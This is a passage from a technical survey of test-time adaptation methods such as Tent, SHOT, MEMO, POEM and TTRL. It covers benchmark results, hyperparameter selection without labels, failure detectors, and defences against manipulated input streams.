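| Method | Tumours, accuracy | Land use, accuracy in the worst region | Wildlife, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 82.0% | 34.8% | 32.2 |
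| CORAL | 77.9% | 34.1% | 27.9 |
| DANN | 68.4% | 34.6% | 31.9 |
| Pseudo-labels | 67.7% | 33.7% | 30.3 |
| FixMatch | 71.0% | 32.1% | 31.0 |
| Noisy Student | 86.7% | 37.8% | 32.1 |
| SwAV | 91.4% | 36.3% | 29.0 |
| True labels for the extra images | not available | 58.7% | 44.0 |

Only Noisy Student and SwAV did better than training on source labels alone, and only on two datasets. On the other five datasets, which cover wealth estimates, wheat detection, molecules, online comments and product reviews, no method clearly helped. All the methods in the table, including the baseline, used data augmentation. Without it, the baseline's accuracy at detecting tumours was 70.8%, so adding augmentation raised accuracy slightly more than then adding SwAV did.

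Faulty code is unlikely to explain these results, because all the methods except CORAL beat the baseline on a standard shift from photographs to sketches. The wildlife test was also harder than usual domain adaptation, since its unlabelled images came from cameras other than the target ones. A more general reason is that the successful methods rely on altering inputs in ways that leave the answer unchanged. But cropping a photograph of a wheat field can remove the wheat heads the model has to find, and few safe alterations exist for molecules or text.

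### Choosing settings without labels

Every gradient-based method needs a learning rate and a number of steps. Liang and colleagues note that researchers often tune these on the test data, which requires labels that a deployed system does not have.

*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this choice matters. The table gives Tent's accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise.

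| Learning rate | 1 step per batch | 3 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 67.2% | 71.3% | 72.5% |
| 0.001 | 69.6% | 73.4% | 73.7% |
| 0.005 | 73.3% | 70.8% | 33.7% |
| 0.01 | 66.7% | 38.5% | 30.5% |
| 0.05 | 26.7% | 16.9% | 19.4% |

A learning rate of 0.005 is the best choice with one step but a very poor one with five. SHOT reached only 57.8% with one step at 0.005, compared with 74.0% at 0.001, so settings that work well for one method may not suit another.

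Even access to the labels did not solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues let a method take up to 50 steps on each batch, used the true labels to pick the most accurate version, and started the next batch from it. Accuracy rose on the first few batches and then fell quickly, because the best version for one batch can be a poor starting point for the next. They therefore estimated each method's potential in two ways. One resets the model after every batch and uses labels to choose the number of steps. The other carries updates forward, using the learning rate and number of steps that turn out best. Both estimates are optimistic, since nobody could make these choices in deployment.

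In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) chose each method's settings using rules that a user could apply without test labels. They tried at least eight combinations of settings per method. Under the first rule, they kept the settings that gave the adapted model the highest accuracy on source images. Under the second, they used the best settings from a different benchmark. Under the other two, they kept the settings that gave the lowest entropy or the most consistent predictions for altered copies of an image. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C with batches of ten images. AdaContrast trains all the weights with a contrastive task and pseudo-labels.

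| Method | Source accuracy | Other benchmark | Lowest entropy | Most consistent | 100 test labels | All test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 28.0% | 31.1% | 1.5% | 29.8% | 30.3% | 31.4% |
| SAR | 27.1% | 28.7% | 8.4% | 31.2% | 30.9% | 31.3% |
| EATA | 28.9% | 14.6% | 2.0% | 23.4% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| AdaContrast | 33.3% | 31.8% | 33.3% | 3.9% | 31.8% | 33.3% |
| MEMO | 24.2% | 23.9% | 22.6% | 24.4% | 23.6% | 25.0% |

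EATA did best when its settings were chosen using all the labels, but with settings copied from another benchmark it did worse than the unadapted model, which scored 18.0%. Across all five datasets, EATA ranked second and Tent sixth when settings were chosen with labels, but Tent beat EATA under four of the five rules for choosing settings without labels. MEMO, which resets the model after each image, ranked fourth with labels and first or second under every label-free rule.

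Choosing settings by entropy fails for methods that minimise entropy, because a collapsed model has the lowest entropy. Cygert and colleagues had more success with rules that measure something the method does not optimise, such as consistency for Tent, which minimises entropy. These combinations failed on longer streams. When the team repeated the CIFAR-100-C images ten times, Tent reached 28.7% accuracy with settings copied from another benchmark and 60.4% with settings chosen using labels. Choosing settings with labels for 100 random test images usually came within a point of the best possible choice, so a small number of labels was more useful than any of the rules.

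According to Cygert and colleagues, only two earlier papers selected settings without target labels. Rusak and colleagues tuned on ImageNet-C and used the resulting settings elsewhere, and Boudiaf and colleagues tested whether settings transferred between scenarios. Tent's results on ImageNet-C support copying settings, while the results for EATA, which has more settings to choose, show the risk.

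Even carefully tuned adaptation often improved little on natural shifts. On DomainNet-126, which contains objects in different visual styles, Tent reached 52.2% accuracy with its best settings, while the unadapted model reached 54.7%. On ImageNet-V2, Tent reached 58.9% and the unadapted model 58.7%. The small batches probably hurt Tent here. MEMO, which does not need a batch, reached 62.9% on ImageNet-V2 with settings chosen by source accuracy, but did slightly worse than the unadapted model on DomainNet-126.

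### Streams that do not wait

*Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (Alfarra, Itani and colleagues, 2023) tests methods on data that arrives at a constant speed, whereas the usual test waits for the method to finish each batch before sending the next. Suppose a batch arrives every 100 milliseconds and a method needs 250. While it works, the next two batches go to an unadapted copy of the model, so only every third batch benefits. If the adapted model is right 60% of the time and the unadapted one 30%, the average is 40%, and a method that keeps pace with 45% accuracy does better. Under this rule, SHOT (2020) beat SAR (2023).

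Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, accept the idea but criticise the details. The stream's speed was tied to the model's prediction time, so the time limit depended on the model rather than the application. The spare copy guaranteed an answer to every batch, but the evaluation did not count its computation. The penalty also rose in jumps, so in the example a method that needs 201 milliseconds would lose as many batches as one that needs 300.

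Their replacement measures time in milliseconds and uses a single model, which misses any batch it cannot process in time. Missed batches count as wrong. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C when 64 images arrive every 39.9 milliseconds, slightly longer than the model needs to process them without adaptation. NEO, LAME and test statistics use no gradients, and CMF is a gradient-based method from 2024.

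| Method | Milliseconds per batch | Accuracy without a time limit | Batches answered | Accuracy over the whole stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 38.7 | 18.2% | 100% | 18.2% |
| NEO | 38.8 | 22.1% | 100% | 22.1% |
| LAME | 40.3 | 17.4% | 98.8% | 17.3% |
| Test statistics | 41.1 | 31.7% | 97.2% | 30.8% |
| Tent | 97.1 | 42.9% | 41.2% | 16.6% |
| ETA | 97.7 | 48.4% | 41.0% | 18.7% |
| CMF | 160.1 | 49.1% | 25.1% | 11.5% |
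| SAR | 195.2 | 44.1% | 20.6% | 7.8% |

In the hardest case, with no spare time, ETA would need 75% accuracy on the batches it reaches to match test statistics. When batches arrive a quarter as often, the ranking is almost the same as without a time limit. Over 240 combinations of corruption and time constraint, CMF came first 29 times and ETA 103 times, mostly where there was moderate slack. ETA loses little accuracy and saves a lot of time, so skipping unhelpful images still helps under most of these limits. Sreeram and colleagues used default settings and a single random seed.

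Another of their tests allows one second of extra computation for each corruption and then freezes the model. All but one of the gradient-based methods dropped to 0.1% accuracy after freezing, which is chance for 1,000 classes. They had discarded the stored normalisation statistics, and the replacements were still unreliable after so few batches. A version of SHOT that keeps the source statistics stayed at 32.2%. Freezing early does not always hurt accuracy this much. *Learning to Generate Gradients for Test-Time Adaptation via Test-Time Training Layers* (2024) reports 68.7% on ImageNet-C when a learned update rule stops after five seconds, and 71.3% without a limit.

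Computing gradients also takes memory, which *forward-only* methods avoid. LAME corrects the network's outputs, NEO corrects its features, and T3A recomputes a typical feature vector for each class from the test images. FOA (2024), from Niu's group, learns a small prompt by trying several candidates on each batch and keeping those that score well. Each candidate needs its own pass through the network, so FOA saves memory but not necessarily time.

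### Adapting on a small device

A phone can store some images, adapt a model to them once while idle, and then use the model without further updates. In *BoTTA*, Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh (2025) tested this routine on CIFAR-10-C and on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

In tests by Danilowski and colleagues, a ResNet-26 correctly classified 26.9% of images with heavy Gaussian noise. After adapting to 128 such images, SHOT reached 37.1% on the full test set, but 45.3% on those 128 images. Testing on the same images used for adaptation, the usual practice, therefore overstates a method's accuracy when data are scarce. With 8,192 images, SHOT reached about 74%. Tent and SAR did not improve accuracy with 512 images or fewer. These figures are lower than in other papers partly because the team did not recompute the normalisation statistics on the test batches.

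SHOT handled missing classes well. After adapting to images from only two of the ten classes, it reached 57.4% accuracy on all ten. It did poorly on mixtures of corruptions, usually scoring below the unadapted model. Its accuracy was 79.9% with one corruption per image and 39.1% with three.

On a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, peak memory use was 1.08 times that of plain prediction for SHOT and 1.05 times for T3A. The large memory gap between Tent and plain prediction on ViT-Base does not appear here, probably because the network is much smaller and the surrounding software takes up most of the memory.

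### Which conditions help and which harm

Zhao and colleagues also tested methods on many kinds of shift, using the optimistic, label-based selection described above. The table gives error rates. Waterbirds tests whether a model recognises birds against unusual backgrounds, and its figure is for the worst group. The "unequal classes" test uses clean CIFAR-10 images whose classes are strongly uneven over the stream. The last column uses corrupted images that arrive in a class-correlated order. In these results, Tent and all of the last four methods except MEMO carry updates forward.

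| Method | CIFAR-10-C, shuffled | CIFAR-10.1 | Office-Home | Waterbirds | Unequal classes | CIFAR-10-C, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 44.3% | 12.8% | 39.2% | 29.1% | 5.5% | 44.3% |
| Test statistics | 27.5% | 19.0% | 39.6% | 38.1% | 64.5% | 79.9% |
| Tent | 21.7% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 24.2% | 62.2% | 79.6% |
| SHOT | 21.0% | 14.8% | 35.5% | 27.0% | 30.0% | 51.2% |
| Test-time training | 20.0% | 13.5% | 42.2% | 24.0% | 6.1% | 29.7% |
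| NOTE | 24.0% | 12.7% | 37.9% | 43.3% | 6.2% | 25.7% |
| MEMO, with resets | 38.1% | 10.8% | 37.6% | 34.3% | 1.2% | 12.7% |

Tent halves the error on shuffled corrupted images but multiplies it by 11 on clean images with unequal class sizes. Test-time training and NOTE kept most of their gains when the order of the test images changed, though part of test-time training's advantage may come from its different training.

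MEMO's figures for unequal and correlated classes look too good. It treats each image separately, so the order of the images should hardly matter, yet its error fell from 38.1% to 12.7% when the stream became correlated. Using labels to select the version probably explains much of this. If a batch is mostly cats, choosing the most accurate version afterwards favours one that has become biased towards predicting "cat".

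An average over corruptions can also hide losses. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) examined one standard network on each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. Tent raised average accuracy by 13.3 points, and using test statistics alone raised it by 12.2. Tent's gain was 4.0 points at the lowest severity and 24.9 at the highest.

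Tent did worse than the unadapted model in six of the 75 cases, and using test statistics did worse in seven. These were mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast and focus, where the network was already right on at least 90% of images. The losses were small, such as 1.1 points for Tent on slightly brightened images. This and the gains on heavy corruptions suggest that a user risks little on shuffled data of this kind. But a user without labels cannot tell how accurate the network is or how severe the corruption is, and so cannot simply switch adaptation off in the harmful cases.

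Guha Majumdar and Saha's version of EATA performed almost the same as test statistics, with an average difference of 0.09 points. They attribute this to EATA's filters, but the cause is more likely one setting than the method itself. Their filter skips an image if its prediction has a cosine similarity above 0.05 with the average of earlier predictions. When that average is spread evenly over ten classes, a fully confident prediction has a similarity of 1/√10, or 0.32, so the filter would reject nearly every image. With 1,000 classes, the similarity is 0.03 and the image passes. A threshold that suits ImageNet can therefore disable EATA on CIFAR-10.

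They also found no collapse over 256 batches without resets, but that stream is much shorter than those in the CCC benchmark, on which Tent did collapse.

Larger batches give better statistics but leave fewer updates for the same number of images. In the same experiments, accuracy with test statistics rose steadily from 82.3% with batches of 32 to 83.6% with 512, while Tent peaked at 85.1% with 128. In *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) found that many methods depend on large batches when used with vision transformers, and that these transformers resist shifts better than older networks.

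Results from one architecture often fail to carry over to another. In the 2026 comparison by Nguyen Phuong and colleagues, Tent helped a vision transformer but hurt a ResNet with group normalisation. In Danilowski and colleagues' tests, doubling the adaptation images from 4,096 to 8,192 lowered SHOT's accuracy on a transformer from 80% to 72%. On ViT-B/16, Sreeram and colleagues found that NEO won 81 of 225 time-limited tests, more than any other method, but none without a time limit. *UniTTA* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines 36 kinds of stream by varying the balance and order of both classes and domains.

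No method's gains hold up in all of these tests. Recomputing normalisation statistics on the test data takes almost no time or tuning and produces most of the benefit on heavy corruptions, but it requires batch normalisation and a steady mixture of classes. Minimising entropy adds a further gain, but it also requires a suitable learning rate and enough time to adapt as the data arrives. MEMO's gains are smaller but hold across settings, and its resets prevent it from degrading over long streams, though it takes about ten times as long as other methods. Self-supervised training holds up better than entropy minimisation when classes are uneven, but it requires control over the original training.

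### The model that adaptation starts from

Zhao and colleagues applied test-time adaptation to versions of the same network saved at different points in its training. The more accurate a version was on corrupted images beforehand, the more accurate it was after adaptation. SHOT made some of the weakest versions less accurate.

Training with AugMix and PixMix, strong augmentation methods that blend altered or unrelated images into the training images, made the unadapted model much more robust, but adaptation then added only a little. After adaptation, these models were still the most accurate of all the fully trained models. A large gain from adaptation can therefore mean that the starting model was weak, and gains reported for an ordinary network may be larger than those a user would see with a robust one.

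Large-scale pretraining has a similar effect. In Schneider and colleagues' tests, models pretrained this way gained nothing from new normalisation statistics. Self-training still helped such models, but prompt tuning added only two or three points to the smaller CLIP model.

The audits in this section mostly used ResNets and vision transformers that are small by 2026 standards, so they don't show how much adaptation would help the largest current models. The CLIP results suggest gains of a few points on familiar kinds of photograph, with room for larger gains where the pretraining data doesn't cover the shift. Pretraining does not protect against every shift. Many of the WILDS models started from weights pretrained on ImageNet or large text collections and still lost much of their accuracy in new domains.

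## From 2023: detecting harmful adaptation without labels

The operator of an adapting model can see its inputs, predictions and confidence, but not which predictions are wrong. The loss can't be relied on to reveal errors, because in Boudiaf and colleagues' experiment the entropy loss kept falling while accuracy collapsed. From 2023, researchers looked for other signals that could reveal a failure in time to act on it.

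An operator may want to know whether a model's accuracy is acceptable, or whether adaptation has lowered it. If an adapted model is right on 40% of images, adaptation has helped if the original model would be right on 15%, but hurt if the original would be right on 50%. Most of the methods below address only whether accuracy is acceptable.

### Estimating accuracy

Press and colleagues turned their finding that entropy minimisation tightens clusters of features into an estimate of accuracy. If a model is accurate on a dataset, its features already form good clusters, so adaptation changes few predictions. If the clusters are poor, many predictions change. The method counts these changes:

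1. The original model classifies 1,000 images.
2. RDumb adapts the model for 1,000 steps.
3. The adapted model classifies the same images again. Each image whose class changed adds its original confidence, as a percentile between 0 and 1, to a total W.
4. The estimated accuracy, in per cent, is 75.66 − 0.32 W + 0.00036 W².

The formula was fitted to a ResNet-50's results on labelled ImageNet images and held-out types of noise. If 200 images change class and their average percentile is 0.5, W is 100 and the estimated accuracy is 47%. Over 23 datasets, the estimates were off by 5.75 points on average, compared with about 8.2 for the best earlier method. However, the formula estimates the model's accuracy before adaptation, so it can identify a severe shift but not a collapse 50,000 steps later.

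*AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) estimates the adapted model's accuracy on each batch. It runs the batch through the model ten more times with *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network's intermediate output. It then measures how often these predictions differ from the model's predictions without dropout.

Suppose 70% of the dropout runs classify an image as a dog and 30% as a cat. Two randomly chosen runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. If 70% of such images are dogs and the rest are cats, a randomly chosen run is wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, which is also 42%. The disagreement rate therefore equals the error rate, provided the runs behave like independently trained models and their votes are calibrated.

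A collapsing model breaks the second condition because its runs agree on wrong answers. AETTA therefore multiplies the disagreement by (E_max/E_avg)³, where E_avg is the entropy of the average prediction over the batch and E_max is its highest possible value. If predictions are spread evenly over the classes, the factor is 1. If E_avg is half the maximum, the factor is 8, and a disagreement of 10% becomes an estimated error of 80%. But if all the runs agree, the estimated error is zero, no matter how unevenly the predictions are spread.

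Lee and colleagues tested six adaptation methods on streams of 15 corruptions without resetting the model. AETTA's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 6.0 points on CIFAR-10-C, 5.7 on CIFAR-100-C and 9.2 on ImageNet-C, compared with 14.0, 17.2 and 15.2 for the best alternative on each dataset. Using the model's average confidence to estimate Tent's accuracy on CIFAR-100-C gave an error of 58 points. AETTA was less reliable for SoTTA, which learns only from confident images, with an error of 19 points on ImageNet-C.

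### Betting on entropies

An operator who checks a model after every batch runs thousands of tests, and an ordinary statistical test repeated that often will eventually raise a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (2026), a paper on monitoring language-model evaluations, reports that a standard test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, rerun after every observation, raised a false alarm on 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another.

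Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, avoid this problem by betting imaginary money. Before deployment, they record the entropies of the model's predictions on unlabelled source images. For each test image, they compute u, the share of source entropies that are lower than the new one. If nothing has changed, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and averages 0.5. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each image by

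1 + ε(u − 0.5)

where ε lies between −2 and 2 and the bettor must choose it before seeing the image. A positive ε is a bet that the model has become less certain, and a negative ε is a bet that it has become more certain.

Suppose ε is 1 and fog makes the model unsure, so that u is 0.9 for every image. Each image then multiplies the wealth by 1.4, so the wealth is 1.4 after one image, 2.7 after three, 14.8 after eight and 20.7 after nine. On clear photographs, u might alternate between 0.9 and 0.1. The factors are then 1.4 and 0.6, so each pair of images multiplies the wealth by 0.84, and the wealth is 0.42 after ten images.

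Without a shift, the game is fair, so no betting strategy can be expected to make money. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) explains that the probability of the wealth ever reaching 1/α is then at most α. Raising an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, however long the stream is.

The method, called POEM, also uses the bets to adapt the model. It learns ε from past images and replaces each u with the target u − (ε/2) u(1 − u). In the fog example, the target for 0.9 is 0.855, so a gradient step lowers the entropy slightly towards the source entropy at rank 0.855. If the model is overconfident, ε becomes negative and the step raises the entropy, which Tent never does. If the data hasn't shifted, ε stays near zero and the model barely changes.

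On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, with images arriving one at a time, POEM raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 51.7% to 67.4%, while EATA reached 64.1%. With a ResNet-50 that uses group normalisation, POEM reached 38.9% and EATA 38.6%. All the methods kept the model's accuracy on clean images, but the others tended to worsen its calibration, which POEM changed very little.

The test detects a change in entropy, which may not mean more mistakes. It also checks only the average of u. If a shift makes the model very sure of half the images and very unsure of the rest, the average can stay at 0.5 and the wealth will not grow.

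### Monitoring the error rate

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, test for a rise in the error rate instead. They build on Podkopaev and Ramdas's *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), whose method requires labels for the test stream. The earlier method uses a *confidence sequence*, which remains valid at every moment of the stream, to compute a lower bound on the model's average error so far. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds the error on source data by more than a set tolerance.

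Schirmer and colleagues compute a lower bound on the model's error without test labels. Their method flags every image on which the model's confidence is below a threshold, then subtracts the share of source images that are flagged but classified correctly. If it flags 45% of the stream, and 10% of source images are flagged but correct, the error on the stream is at least 35%, before allowing for sampling error. With a source error of at most 20% and a tolerance of 5 points, the method raises an alarm once the bound passes 25%.

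The bound holds if the share of the stream flagged by mistake is at most the share flagged by mistake on the source plus the share of the stream made up of errors that the method misses. Adaptation changes a model's confidence, so after each update the method chooses a new threshold using 1,000 labelled source images. With the settings in the experiments, the probability of a false alarm over the whole stream is at most 20% if the inputs are independent.

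The monitor raised no alarm on clean ImageNet images or on satellite images where the error rose but remained within the tolerance. On images with heavy Gaussian noise, it raised an alarm within 25 steps for all four adaptation methods tested. Because the monitor compares the error with that on clean images, it can raise an alarm even when adaptation is helping, and restoring the original model would then increase the error.

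The researchers also made Tent collapse by setting a very high learning rate, and the monitor detected the collapse shortly afterwards. A collapsed model is wrong on most of the labelled source images too, so the best threshold flags almost everything. Damage that affected only the target data would be harder to detect this way. For methods that adapt only the last layer, confidence gave too loose a bound, and the distance to the nearest class centre worked better.

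### What to do after an alarm

The simplest response to harmful adaptation is to restore the original model. Lee and colleagues reset it when AETTA's last five accuracy estimates are lower than the five before, or when an estimate falls below 20%. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with never resetting.

| Adaptation method | Reset by AETTA | Reset at each new corruption |
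|---|---|---|
| Tent | +36.8 | +38.9 |
| EATA | +48.6 | +22.2 |
| CoTTA | +1.6 | +1.5 |
| SAR | −5.7 | −3.3 |
| RoTTA | −6.0 | −7.6 |
| SoTTA | −5.0 | +0.7 |

The average gain of 11.7 points comes almost entirely from the two methods that were failing. The three most stable methods lost 5 to 6 points each because the resets discarded useful learning.

Fixed reset schedules are hard to transfer between methods. Resetting every 1,000 steps worked well for RDumb, but when Lim and colleagues used that interval in their own method, average accuracy was 7.7%, compared with 38.3% with adaptive timing. In *Maintain Plasticity in Long-timescale Continual Test-time Adaptation* (2024), an adaptive trigger did about as well as the best hand-tuned interval for RDumb.

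A gentler option is to keep the old model running while testing an update and roll back if the update does worse, as VANE does for robots. Other methods pull the adapted model towards the original. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) weakens this pull when the original model's predictions are uncertain. Its guarantee does not cover cases where those predictions are confident but wrong. The method still limited the harm in a test that shuffled the original model's classes, but the test had only three runs per condition.

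### Shifts that mislead the detectors

All of these detectors use a proxy for the missing labels, and under some shifts every proxy fails. In the example of the two rotated clusters, a model that classifies every point correctly under one possible labelling classifies every point incorrectly under the other. An estimator without labels gives the same accuracy estimate in both cases, so in one of them it is off by at least 50 percentage points.

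If the model remains confident, all the signals are reassuring. Few predictions change during adaptation, the dropout runs agree, the entropies match those of the source, and the monitor flags few images. This happens in practice with a model that relies on colour in ColoredMNIST.

Unequal classes can cause the opposite error, a false alarm. Suppose a two-class model classifies nearly all of a clinic's patients correctly, and 90% of the patients are healthy. The average prediction then has 47% of the maximum entropy, so AETTA multiplies the disagreement by 9.7. A harmless disagreement of 5% becomes an estimated error of 48%. Bar and colleagues acknowledge that label shift could also trigger needless adaptation in their method. Their guarantee against false alarms still holds, but it covers only the case where the entropies have not changed.

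### What a few labels buy

In the two-cluster example, one correct label from either cluster would show which labelling is right. *Active test-time adaptation* has a person label a few examples during deployment, and its gains over label-free methods indicate how much those methods lose by not having labels.

In *WISE-ATTA*, Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026) label at most one image per batch of 64, choosing the one whose prediction has moved furthest from that of a slowly averaged copy of the model. The table gives the error of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C.

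| Method | Labels per batch | One stream, no resets | Reset at each new corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 0 | 70.9% | 56.9% |
| ETA | 0 | 56.9% | 52.0% |
| WISE-ATTA | 1 | 53.3% | 51.6% |

Compared with ETA, the labels improved results by 3.6 points on the long stream but by only 0.4 points when the model was reset at the right moments. Labels therefore helped mainly by preventing the slow decline that well-timed resets also prevent. They helped more on natural shifts. With one label for every five batches (320 images), a vision transformer's error on sketches fell from 66.8% to 59.1%.

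Labels can also be used to decide whether to adapt at all. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes PORTAL, a controller that chooses between the unchanged model and several adapted versions. One label is enough to score all of them on an image, and only images on which they disagree help it choose. PORTAL stops requesting labels when the remaining ones could not change its choice, or when the possible gain is too small to justify them.

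On PACS images grouped by class, recomputing the normalisation statistics and averaging over flipped copies lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 22.6%. PORTAL avoided this damage but, at 51.3%, barely improved on the unadapted model. On CIFAR-10-C, where the same adaptation worked well throughout, PORTAL came within 0.4 points of always adapting. PORTAL needed about 612 labels over the 15 corruptions, while a simpler selection rule needed 7,065 for similar accuracy.

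Labels help only if the labelled images are representative. Suppose the adapted model is 4 points better than the original overall, but 2 points worse on the kind of images that were labelled. If the difference between the models on a single image has a standard deviation of 0.5, choosing between them with 25 labels gives the wrong model 58% of the time, and choosing with 2,500 labels gives the wrong model 98% of the time. Zhang and colleagues derive the formula used in this example.

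Choosing what to label again relies on unreliable signals. WISE-ATTA, for example, uses entropy to decide which batches to label. Chen, George and colleagues (2026) warn in *EviATTA*, a paper on outlining organs and lesions in medical images, that models are often overconfident under large shifts, so methods that pick uncertain images miss some that need correction. Their method separates uncertainty caused by the shift from ambiguity in the image itself. Huzaifa and colleagues also found that the benefit of active methods drops sharply when labels arrive late.

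### Manipulated test streams

The shifts discussed so far were accidental, but a model that learns from its users' inputs can also be influenced by a user who wants it to fail. A manipulated input can change an adapting model's normalisation statistics or parameters and so cause errors on other people's inputs, whereas in a fixed model it affects only its own prediction. Sheng and colleagues saw a similar effect when manipulated images entered a method's cache.

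*MedBN* (2024) reports that leading adaptation methods were notably vulnerable to attack, including those with stability modules. But *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that earlier tests could overstate the danger by assuming the attacker had unrealistic advantages, such as full knowledge of the model or access to other users' inputs. Under more realistic assumptions, it found adaptation methods more robust than previously believed. The risk therefore depends heavily on what an attacker knows and on whether different users' inputs share a batch or a model.

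Several defences limit how much one input can influence the rest. Mixing in the stored normalisation statistics reduces the harm but does not remove it, according to *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023). *MedBN* replaces each batch's mean with its median. For the values 1, 1, 1, 1 and 21, the mean is 5 but the median is 1, so a single extreme value has little effect. Adding *MedBN* to existing methods consistently made them more robust.

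*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) instead protects the predictions that drive the updates. The method makes several copies of each image, blurs or filters each one to weaken fine detail, and drops the copy whose features agree least with the others. It then passes a weighted average of the predictions for the remaining copies to the adaptation method. This made several adaptation methods more resilient to attack on three datasets while keeping accuracy on ordinary images competitive. The attacker in these tests prepared the images on a different model, so the results do not cover someone who can design inputs against the defence itself. Methods such as MEMO reset after every image, so one user's input cannot affect another's prediction.

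## From 2024: language models that adapt to the questions they are asked

From 2024, researchers used label-free updates to help language models remember long texts and to raise their accuracy on questions they often get wrong, such as hard mathematics questions. The second purpose differs from adapting an image classifier to fog. Fog hides things the classifier already knows how to recognise, so adaptation can at best restore the accuracy it had on clear photographs.

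### Layers that train while they read

A language model processes text as *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. A Transformer, the usual design, compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. A recurrent network compresses the earlier text into a *hidden state* of fixed size, which keeps the work per token constant but loses detail.

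A 2024 paper that kept the title *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* makes the hidden state a small model with weights W, and reading a token means training on it:

ℓ(W; x_t) = ‖f(θ_K x_t; W) − θ_V x_t‖²

W_t = W_{t−1} − η ∇ℓ(W_{t−1}; x_t)

z_t = f(θ_Q x_t; W_t)

The small model f learns to predict one view of the token, θ_V x_t, from another, θ_K x_t. The layer then uses the updated weights to compute its output z_t from a third view. The outer loop, which is ordinary training on next-token prediction, learns the three views. As in meta-tailoring, the original training prepares the model for the updates.

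Suppose W is a single number, currently 1, and the first two views of a token are 2 and 3. The prediction is 2, the loss is 1 and the gradient is −4. A step with η = 0.1 raises W to 1.4, which gives a prediction of 2.8 and a loss of 0.04. If a later token has a third view of 2 and W has not changed much, the layer outputs about 2.8, which is close to the earlier token's second view of 3.

In the TTT-Linear variant, f is a matrix, and in TTT-MLP it is a two-layer network. The outer loop can also learn the starting weights W_0 and a step size that depends on the token. Learning W_0 made training much more stable.

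The link to memory is exact in a simple case. If W starts at zero and the layer takes one step of size ½ on all the earlier tokens together, W becomes Σ v_i k_iᵀ, where k_i and v_i are the first two views of token i. The output for a third view q is then Σ v_i (k_i·q). This is linear attention, a variant of the Transformer's comparison with earlier tokens that takes less computation.

Later versions extended the idea to longer inputs. Titans, which Google researchers released around the start of 2025, stores more from tokens that its memory predicts badly and lets old content fade. In 2025, Karan Dalal and colleagues added test-time training layers to a video generator to produce one-minute clips. At the end of that year, a group including Dalal and Yu Sun published a version without the special layer, a Transformer that attends only to recent tokens and trains some of its weights on next-token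 prediction as it reads. With 128,000 tokens of text, it ran 2.7 times as fast as a Transformer with full attention. In 2026, researchers also studied a simpler method in which an unmodified model trains on the user's prompt for a few steps of next-token prediction, answers, and then discards the changes.

### Majority answers as rewards

Developers usually train language models to reason by sampling several solutions to a problem and rewarding those whose final answer matches a known one. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning, replaced the known answer with a vote:

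1. The model writes 64 solutions to a test question, with some randomness in each.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the pseudo-label.
3. Each solution receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.
4. An update based on 32 of the solutions makes the rewarded ones more probable and the others less so.

The method passes over the whole test set many times (10 times for 500 questions, 80 times for 30) and is then tested on the same questions, which makes it closer to SHOT than to online Tent. Test-time prompt tuning for vision-language models also relied on agreement, but among altered copies of an image. This method gets its variety from random sampling, so nobody has to decide which alterations are harmless.

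Suppose the model is asked for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 20, which is 210. Of ten sampled solutions, six answer 210, two answer 190, one answers 200 and one answers 420. If each answer of 210 gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49. The usual update rule subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the six correct solutions each get a weight of +0.82 and the other four each get −1.22. The update makes the model more likely to answer 210.

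Suppose the question is how many posts a 100-metre fence needs if there is one every 10 metres, including both ends. The answer is 11, but many solvers divide 100 by 10 and answer 10. Six solutions give 10, three give 11 and one gives 9. The weights are again +0.82 for the majority answer and −1.22 for the others, but the update now reinforces the mistake and makes 11 less likely.

Taking more samples does not help when the model favours a wrong answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two kinds of error. In one, the majority of the samples differs from the answer the model favours, which becomes rarer as the number of samples grows. In the other, the favoured answer is itself wrong. With two possible answers and a model that gives the right one 60% of the time, the majority is wrong in 25%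 of cases with 11 samples and about 2% with 101. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong in 75% of cases with 11 samples and 98% with 101.

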